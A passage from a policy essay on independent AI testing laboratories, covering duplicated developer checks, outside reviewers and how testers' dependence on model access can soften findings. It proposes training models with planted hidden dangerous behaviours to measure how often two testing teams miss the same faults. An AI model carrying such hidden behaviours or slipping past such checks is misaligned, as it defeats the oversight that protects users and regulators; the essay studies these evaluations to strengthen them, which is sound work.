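Developers should also be required to keep running their own checks, either by law or as a condition of using the laboratory's. Duplicated research counts as waste in the economic argument for a laboratory, but a duplicated check can be worth the extra work. To keep the two checks independent, the developer could submit its results to the laboratory before seeing the laboratory's. The law should require developers to test properly without punishing them for bad results they report honestly, since Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results may deter some companies from rigorous testing.

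The two sides could then measure how much their errors overlap. Researchers could train 100 models with hidden dangerous behaviours and give them to both teams without revealing what was wrong. If each team missed ten, both would be expected to miss about one of the same models if their errors were independent, and five or six if the correlation were 0.5. Making the models would be expensive, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, a rough measurement would be better than the guesses everyone now has to use.

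Outside reviewers can question assumptions that both teams share. They need to see the raw data and failed experiments as well as the finished report. This review takes weeks and gives more people access to confidential information. Reviewers from AI safety may have trained with the people they are reviewing, so including a statistician and an accident investigator from another industry would help.

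### How dependence on access softens findings

None of these safeguards helps much if the laboratory is afraid to report what it finds. A tester that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. It may study less contentious questions, describe a failure as a "limitation", or delay publishing until the model is out of date. Each choice can look reasonable on its own. METR has admitted that it sometimes omitted unflattering claims, and other testers probably do the same without disclosing it.

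Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues moved some of the factories to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ending the auditors' dependence on their clients. An AI laboratory may not need a developer's fee, but losing access to a developer's models could hurt it as much as losing a fee would hurt an auditor, especially if the laboratory's main study compares five companies.

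A legal right to access models would remove much of this pressure. Without one, the laboratory can write down which results would count as a failure before testing, so that nobody has to decide how to describe the results after seeing them. It can also have one team negotiate access and another write the reports. An outside reviewer could keep the first draft sent to the developer and publish how many findings the laboratory later dropped or toned down.
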